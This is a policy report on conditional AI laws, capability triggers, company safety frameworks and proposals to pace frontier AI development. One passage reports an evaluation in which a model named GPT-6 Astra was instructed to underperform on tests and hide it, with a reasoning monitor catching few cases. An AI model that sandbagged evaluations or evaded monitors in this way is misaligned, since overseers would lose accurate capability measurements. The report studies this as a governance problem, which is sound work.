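The Commission can act sooner on a single model. It can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. This serves as an emergency measure for a model that is more dangerous than expected from its training computation.

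Both powers have limits. The Commission can change which models the duties cover, but it can't add new duties. Winter and Bullock credit the act with sophisticated updating mechanisms but point out that its core definitions stay fixed. Their example is the act's focus on models instead of the companies that make them, which has left developers unsure when a modified model counts as a new one. This could matter a good deal for automated research, because a company may change an internal model many times between releases.

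### Conditional commitments between governments

Governments can also make conditional promises to one another. The EU, for example, offered to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable commitments. The EU never considered this condition met, so it kept the 20% target.

Two AI powers could do something similar through domestic law. Each legislature could pass limits on its own developers that take effect only once the other country's limits are in force. Neither country would then have to restrain its companies alone, which in Gan's main example makes the leader lose its lead after a year. The two laws would serve some of the purposes of a treaty, and the legislatures could pass them separately.

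With such laws, governments would not have to draft and ratify rules during the response, but each would still have to find out whether the other was enforcing its law. The condition that triggers the laws would also be hard to word. If it required only that the other country had passed a law, an unenforced law would satisfy it. If it required proof of enforcement, inspectors would have to be at work before either law applied.

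### Four proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had four proposals that would each let the federal government stop a dangerous frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in July. It is narrower and would give the main power to the Department of Homeland Security.

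| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | "Serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | Halt a model |
| SAFE AI Act, ordinary powers | A model seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) setting requirements | Block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow, require human oversight |
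| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | New regulator in Commerce | Refuse approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A model is dangerous | New regulator in Commerce | Block the model, but not set binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | DHS | Order the company to shut down or limit the model |

SAFE would probably shorten the observation lag the most, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing. MONITOR would require approval before release, so a company could presumably use a model for its own research first.

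The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency orders would be available almost immediately but that most other measures would start after 18 months. Officials could use the emergency orders only if they could show an immediate danger. When a company's models begin to speed up its research, officials may see a reason for concern long before then. SAFE would let them respond at that point by limiting how fast capabilities grow, but only once the relevant measures had started. Even if the president had signed SAFE on December 5, 2026, those measures would not start until June 2028.

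Under the Kill Switch Act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. An ordinary rule takes a median of 12 months from draft to final version, so DHS might hold a shutdown power for a year or more before anyone knew which models it applied to. Congress could avoid this delay by listing in the law a few types of model to be covered from the first day and letting CISA adjust the list.

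The same bill would do more than the others to shorten the last stage of the response. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that had built and tested such a switch could obey an order in minutes or hours. The maximum fines would be $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call.

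None of the proposals is close to becoming law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors were asking experts for comments when they released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, senators expected no progress on the three AI bills then before them, including another kill-switch bill (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

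### How a trigger can weaken a power

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows why the wording of a trigger matters. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

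The numbers give companies more certainty than a phrase like "serious and immediate danger", and a judge can apply them more consistently. But the harm would not have happened yet, so officials would have to predict its size from tests. The draft would also make the government prove the risk to a court before it could block a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, so even after the trigger was met, the block would have to wait for a lawsuit. Anthropic said it would rewrite some of the text after safety advocates objected.

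Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The export controls of June 2026 support this concern, because the Commerce Department imposed them without having to prove a billion-dollar risk to a judge. If a court decided that a new, specific law had replaced such general powers, officials' authority would be clearer, but they could use it less often.

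A law can set a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for stopping a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July version of FRONTIER, notes that the bill had four separate definitions of a "critical safety incident", three of which required no actual harm. Companies would have had to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal draft. The essay criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. A lower threshold for reporting is partly sensible, since a false alarm does far less harm when it leads only to a report. But if the law provides nothing between a report and a shutdown, officials who see a problem growing can't act until it becomes an emergency.

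*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A model that became more dangerous would move up a level and face stricter safeguards, which its developer would already know about. The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the levels. That seems optimistic, because officials would have to agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, as well as how much a model could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

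### Legal objections and replies

One objection is that Congress cannot hand over its lawmaking power. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient standard that some commentators expected the Supreme Court to tighten. So far the Court has kept it, most recently in a 2025 case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Court has also accepted conditional laws since at least 1892, when it upheld a statute that let the president suspend duty-free imports from countries that treated American goods unfairly. A law with a stated trigger and a fixed consequence leaves an agency less to decide than most regulatory statutes do. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities is more open to the objection, because officials would choose the limits.

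Courts are also more suspicious of laws that let private parties regulate others, which creates a risk for MONITOR and FRONTIER because both depend on independent testers. Congress can reduce this risk by having the testers report facts while the Commerce Department makes the decision.

Courts also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. This is a serious obstacle for an agency that stretches an old law to cover frontier AI, as it was for OSHA's vaccination rule. It gives Congress a reason to grant new powers explicitly before an emergency, so on balance it supports conditional rules.

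Companies could object that an emergency order takes away their property without a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine if it endangered the public. The owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. An AI law could offer something similar, and SAFE's sponsors promise due process. A quick hearing might be harder to hold for AI, though, because a judge can understand an unstable mine more easily than a disputed test of a model's abilities.

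The risk of political abuse is harder to answer. An administration could use an emergency power to hurt a company it disliked, and the evidence would often be secret. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies in September 2026 over how little they had disclosed about their tests of frontier models, amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption. The lawsuit shows how hard it is for outsiders to rule out abuse, though it doesn't prove that any occurred.

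Lawmakers can limit the danger by applying one published trigger to every developer, requiring written reasons, letting courts review an order within days, and making the order expire unless officials renew it. Winter and Bullock also suggest narrowing the authority that agencies receive and keeping them answerable to Congress and the White House. White House oversight would not help much if the White House were the source of the abuse, so independent courts and Congress matter more. Refusing to pass a law would not fully protect against abuse either, because officials already have blunt powers that can take a model off the market, as the June export controls showed. Those powers come with fewer conditions than a well-written emergency law would impose.

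### Preparing, waiting or acting now

Winter and Bullock make the main case for preparing first. They oppose strict early rules but warn that building expertise and legal powers takes years, and they think AI might transform society within ten. With so much at stake, they would spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This argument works well for spending but less well for emergency powers, whose main drawback is the risk of misuse.

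Supporters of waiting put more weight on the damage that early rules can do. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which government would mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Economists argue more formally that a decision that is hard to reverse is often worth postponing if better information is coming, even when it looks worthwhile today. AI rules fit this description fairly well, because companies and officials adjust to a rule and then resist changing it. But postponing has value only if the government can still act in time once it has the information.

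Supporters of binding limits believe that enough information is already available. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16 (ARI, 2026). The groups cite the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence of catastrophic risk. They ask for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and urge Congress to leave states free to go further.

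A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the three groups can disagree without any of them being unreasonable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. An unprevented disaster costs 100, a strict rule costs 20, and preparing a conditional rule costs 2. If the government acts now, it pays 20 whatever happens. If it waits, it learns whether the danger is real and makes a rule only if it needs one, but with probability p the rule comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is

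0.3 × [(1 − p) × 20 + p × 100]

Preparation adds 2 to this cost but lowers p. The table shows the result for three assumptions about the time available.

| Time available | Chance of being late: from scratch / prepared | Wait | Prepare | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 5% / 0% | 7.2 | 8.0 | 20 |
| Some | 80% / 10% | 25.2 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Very little | 100% / 70% | 30.0 | 24.8 | 20 |

Each strategy has the lowest cost in one row. The table assumes that a rule written now would work, which favors acting now. If that rule had a 50% chance of missing the danger, acting now would cost 35 on average and be the worst choice in every row.

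The first row is hard to defend given the durations measured so far, because most new rules would arrive too late even if work on them started at an early milestone, unless progress slowed. Choosing between the other two rows is harder because it depends on how soon research becomes largely automated. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in November, the third row would apply, because there would be too little time even to pass the law that contains the trigger. If it arrives several years later, preparation would be the better choice.

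In April 2026 Winter and Bullock were warning mainly against regulating too much. But by July Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was urging Congress to pass a federal law, and called one draft, the Great American AI Act, the best framework proposed so far. Bullock still judged that draft harmful on balance, because it would have overridden many state laws. California's speed supports this worry. The state adopted SB 53 in nine months, so a weak federal law that blocked the states could close one of the quicker routes to a binding rule.

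Preparing a conditional rule also requires some action now. Officials cannot use a trigger that nobody measures, so reporting and independent testing must apply from the start. Those duties are much less burdensome than limits on development. Winter and Bullock calculate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A more useful version would require more information, including the share of research that AI leads and how it changes from month to month. Congress could make the reporting and testing duties binding immediately and leave the heavier restrictions to a trigger, whereas SAFE as drafted would delay most of its measures for 18 months.

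## Do triggers set in advance work when the condition is met?

The conditional law in the invented example took 3.5 months from milestone to compliance because everyone did what the law required. Real triggers have worked less consistently. Stock exchanges have acted on one trigger within seconds, while governments left another unused for six years. AI companies have added safeguards when a model reached a threshold, but they have also rewritten their rules at about the same time.

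### Three triggers outside AI

US stock exchanges use automatic triggers called circuit breakers. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. As the pandemic spread in 2020, the index reached the 7% limit on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading stopped each time without anyone having to decide. The exchanges later concluded that the system had worked as intended. The halt on March 16 came almost as soon as the market opened. It gave traders time to think but did not reverse the panic, and the index ended the day down 12%.

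A badly designed automatic trigger can do harm just as quickly. China introduced circuit breakers on January 4, 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%. Share prices hit both limits that day and again on January 7, perhaps partly because traders rushed to sell before the breakers halted trading. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days.

The return of UN sanctions on Iran depended on a country choosing to act. The UN lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, but any country still in the deal could start a "snapback" by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but a veto here could only stop the Council from keeping the old ones lifted.

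France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions on Iran returned 30 days later, as designed. But Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. The three countries spent the next six years trying to save the deal, and gave notice about seven weeks before their right to restore the sanctions was due to expire. The United States had tried to use the same right in 2020, but most of the Council rejected its notice because it had left the deal. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions that returned in 2025.

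The World Health Organization's emergency declaration for COVID-19 depended on expert judgement. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency if an outbreak is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Its expert committee met on January 22 and 23 and split almost evenly, so the director-general waited. A week later, confirmed cases had risen from about 600 to almost 8,000. The committee met again on January 30 and supported a declaration, which the director-general made that day.

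An independent panel later concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration. The declaration let the WHO issue recommendations, which countries could ignore.

| Trigger | Who decided | From condition to decision | From decision to consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, 2020 | Nobody; computers read the index | Seconds | None |
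| Iran snapback, 2025 | Any country still in the deal | Over 6 years from the first breaches | 30 days |
| WHO emergency, 2020 | Director-general, advised by experts | 30 days from the first report | Same day, but only recommendations |

A share index suits an automatic rule because it is public, changes every second and is hard for one company to manipulate. A 15-minute trading halt also does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Measures of automated research have few of these advantages.

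Giving someone the right to invoke a rule avoids the need for a majority, but the holder may hesitate for political reasons. An expiry date seems to reduce that hesitation. A committee of experts can judge a danger that nobody defined precisely in advance, but it tends to wait when its members disagree. Waiting can matter when a danger grows quickly. In January 2020, confirmed COVID-19 cases were doubling about every two days.

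### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under version 2.2 of its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which required specific safeguards when a model reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it.

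*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The company added software that checks requests and answers for weapons-related content, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Because the model is so large, a thief would need time to copy it at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

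Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) threshold is a good example of a company threshold working as intended. The safeguards were ready on launch day because Anthropic had started on them early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged that its previous model did not need ASL-3, but expected that one of the next models might.

But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic's (2026) change log shows that version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the launch, removed from the security standard any duty to stop thefts by insiders who could get access to systems that process the model. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been clarifying what it had always meant. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic being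 unable to meet the broader standard by launch. Either way, outsiders could do little about it because such policies were voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that month.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

The next two thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned automated research. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically speed up progress. At the second threshold, Anthropic would need, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop theft by foreign states.

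On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of these thresholds. It added that confirming this was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Under the old version, Anthropic promised to restrict releasing a model and training stronger ones if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as "hard commitments". It does promise to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

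Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave better evidence but took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. A single company might be unable to achieve some later safeguards, and governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.

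Anthropic's former promises may have been unrealistic from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was written by the person who led the policy's rewrite, who had pushed for it for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic kept the promise it could meet but dropped the more demanding ones before they applied. The points in its defence are fair, but they make company thresholds look less dependable.

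The new text soon needed revision. Readers could interpret its threshold for automated research as a doubling of either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Staff estimated at about that time that AI had made them several times as productive, so the company would probably have already crossed a threshold based on productivity. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth version in less than five months, took effect on July 8.

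### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

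OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
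| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused work that fell short of the new controls |
| August 18 | Still held back its largest planned training run, while smaller ones continued |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI broke its promise, because some development of Astra continued throughout. But the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company could argue that it did so on August 7, when it listed the new controls. It could also argue that the rule applied only once it had confirmed the rating on September 1. Both arguments are possible because the framework left OpenAI to write the Critical standard later and to judge whether it had met that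 standard.

The work was substantive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Staff are expected to pause the work if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. But the announcement gives no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have delayed the release.

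The two-week training pause also followed the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold alone led to a narrower pause, and Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI first announced that it might be Critical. Still, OpenAI responded faster than any government did to the July incident, and it changed how it worked before releasing the model.

OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its thresholds. The framework may well have needed updating, but a company that revises its rules when its models are this close to the thresholds already knows which changes would suit it.

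### How triggers go out of date

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. It would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as leading models from earlier that year. DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. The model would have been far below both thresholds.

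Supporters of the bill could reply that it was aimed at future models more dangerous than any available in 2024, so it would not have missed a dangerous model by leaving out DeepSeek's. That is true, but later developers could presumably build a dangerous model cheaply too. This possibility was one of the governor's reasons for the veto.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that first requires 10^26 calculations then requires about 3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two. If AI doubles the rate at which methods improve, the requirement falls ninefold each year instead of threefold, to about 10^24 after two years.

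The European Commission's procedure for changing its threshold takes about four to seven months. In seven months, a threshold that was right at the start would become 1.9 times too high at the old pace of improvement, or 3.6 times too high at double that pace. A fixed threshold can also become too strict as companies keep spending more on training, and may then cover many ordinary models while missing an efficient one that is more dangerous.

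Extra computation used when a model answers can also clearly improve its performance, and training thresholds don't count it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% with the same training but 172 times as much computation spent on the puzzles.

Astra's test results illustrate the weaknesses described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded OpenAI's guide scores on three of four tests for High biological capability, but two of the four may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI also instructed Astra to underperform on tests and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases on one test and none on another. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides its abilities without being told to. But OpenAI concluded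 that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably, in which case a model that hid its abilities could easily avoid a trigger that depends on test scores.

### Keeping a trigger up to date

One way to address these problems is to use several measures together. SB 1047 used two, but it covered only models that exceeded both, so a model could escape by falling below either one. A rule that applies when any measure is exceeded is harder to escape but produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator has three measures, each of which misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

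| The rule applies when a model exceeds | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 3% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 66% | 0.1% |

The first option suits a reporting duty, while the second might suit a restriction. The errors would probably not be independent, because a model that hides its abilities could do badly on every test at once, so the measures should be of different kinds. The EU's AI Act does this to some extent by letting the Commission consider test results and how many businesses use a model, as well as training computation.

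Anthropic's 2025 policy used two triggers to decide when a model needed full testing. Testing was due if "effective compute", which counts both computation and better methods, had risen fourfold, or after six months of improvements to how the company adapted and used its models. The second trigger was based on time because Anthropic had no good way to measure those improvements. A calendar rule still works when a measurement fails, but the interval has to shorten as research speeds up. If progress became twice as fast, the company would need to test every three months to keep the same margin.

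Another way to keep a threshold current is to review it on a schedule. California's SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, but it requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The definitions don't change until the legislature acts, so an outdated number could easily stay in the law for another year or two. It is faster to let an agency change the definition itself, as described earlier. But the agency could also weaken the definition under pressure from companies, so it should have to publish its reasons.

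A simpler way to make a trigger last longer is to set it as a percentage instead of a fixed number, as the circuit breakers show. When the exchanges introduced them in 1988, trading stopped if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the limit to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was only about 4.5%, and trading stopped on a day when many people thought a halt unnecessary. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year, so the limits now rise and fall with the market. They still had to lower the percentages after May 2010, when prices fell about 9% within minutes without reaching the 10% limit.

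An AI rule could likewise cover every model that performs within a set margin of the best one. This threshold would not need updating each year, and it would suit duties that should always apply to the leading developers, such as reporting. But it would be a poor trigger for stopping a model, since the best model is not necessarily dangerous.

### When triggers seem to hold

These cases are too few to prove a general rule, but the triggers that worked have something in common. Under both the Iran snapback and Anthropic's ASL-3 rule, doubt or deadlock led to action, because somebody had to make a case for doing nothing. The default for the WHO's committee was not to act, and its disagreement delayed the decision by a week.

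Preparation also seems to matter a lot. The exchanges knew exactly how to stop trading, and Anthropic had started building its safeguards before it needed them. But OpenAI had not written its Critical standard, so it had to work out what the rule required while it was developing the model.

A trigger is less dependable when the organisation it constrains can rewrite it. Publishing every change, as Anthropic does, helps, but the company can still change the trigger when it is convenient. A law could reduce this problem by holding a company to the version of its policy in force when it began training a model, unless a regulator approved the change. The company would then have to follow some outdated rules until training ended.

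OpenAI's threshold for automated research lacks most of these features. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the second condition. It would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, just when continuing was most valuable to it. OpenAI rated Astra below even the High threshold for self-improvement, so it still has time to specify the Critical safeguards before it needs them.

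## Could slowing development give lawmakers the time they need?

Slower development would help a government meet the warning-time condition by lengthening the warning, whereas conditional rules help by shortening the government's response. In the invented example with a 24-month response and an end point 18 months away, the rule would arrive on time if developers took six months longer to reach the end point.

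### From the employees' letter to a waiting period

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

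They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company can risk slowing down alone, even though many AI leaders think progress may soon have to slow.

Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but calls for a law requiring companies to wait before using a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to stop companies from letting models build their successors without human involvement, while still allowing routine uses of AI in research.

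Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter slowdown. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future models. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by then.

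### Four kinds of limit

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. The proposals so far mostly use four kinds of limit.

| Limit | Example | How outsiders could check it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60–90 days | Auditors inspect what the new model is doing | Call research "testing", or improve models in steps too small to count |
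| Cap on computing power for capabilities research | 15% of the company's total | Auditors check records of every job on the company's chips | Hide chips or mislabel jobs |
| Minimum share for outside customers | 70% | Auditors check that the customers are real | Pay a customer to generate training data |
| Limit on assessed risk | 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Outside assessors work inside the company | Put pressure on the assessors |

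A waiting period does not stop research, because staff can carry on with the previous model. Suppose research runs at *a* times its old pace with the previous model and *b* times with the new one. A wait of *w* months then delays later progress by

w × (1 − a/b)

months. If the new model would raise the speedup from 1.8 to 2, a three-month wait causes a delay of about nine days. If it would raise the speedup from 2 to 4, the same wait causes a delay of six weeks. A waiting period therefore does little unless each model speeds up research much more than the last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) treats this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to cost little.

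The wait also comes at a useful time for officials, after the new model exists but before it has sped up any research. Outsiders working at METR's usual speed could probably test a new model within 60 days, but perhaps not within 14. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 15 days California allows for reporting a safety incident.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting computing power instead. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The company would log the user, chip type and hours for every job, and label each job as capabilities research or other work. An independent auditor would check the published totals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a waiting period needs such records too, because a company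 could otherwise run the new model on chips that nobody monitors.

In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap on research could be using 21%. A cap set as a share of computing power also allows more research as the company buys chips. If a company cut its research share from 64% to 15% but doubled its total computing power every six months, it would be using as much computing power for research after about a year as it did before the cut.

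A minimum share for customers has a similar effect but makes it clearer where the freed computing power goes. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. Setting the customers' share at 100% would amount to a pause. The project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, to stop them from using customers as research contractors. Safety research is harder to police because much of it also improves capabilities. The project would make companies publish it, so that any advance would also help their competitors.

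A limit on assessed risk comes closest to what governments care about. A company with good safeguards could move faster, and one that caught a model misbehaving would have a strong reason to withdraw it. But Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. They might also demand a halt too late for the company to comply. Anthropic's trouble with its own ambiguous thresholds suggests these worries are realistic.

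elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a cap with a limit on which models may do research, because the cap slows progress immediately and the other limit helps more in the long run.

### How much time the limits would gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. The table adds Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap and, for comparison, a government action that took about as long.

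| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Government action of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Chip rule of November 2026, filing to effect (3 days) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | US bank rescue law of 2008 (18 days) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | First WHO report of COVID-19 to emergency declaration (30 days) |
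| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Pandemic rule on Medicare and Medicaid (66 days) |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | China's generative AI measures (4 months) |
| 15% cap on research computing power | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | US rule, draft to final (median 12 months) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, but the true effect could plausibly be small, since researchers keep working and the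 later run can use whatever they find.

These delays are counted from a date that is much less certain than the delays themselves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result has real value. The adapted model predicts that AI will first outperform top experts in February 2029, or in June 2027 if its judgment improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. That one assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times the gain from a 60-to-90-day wait.

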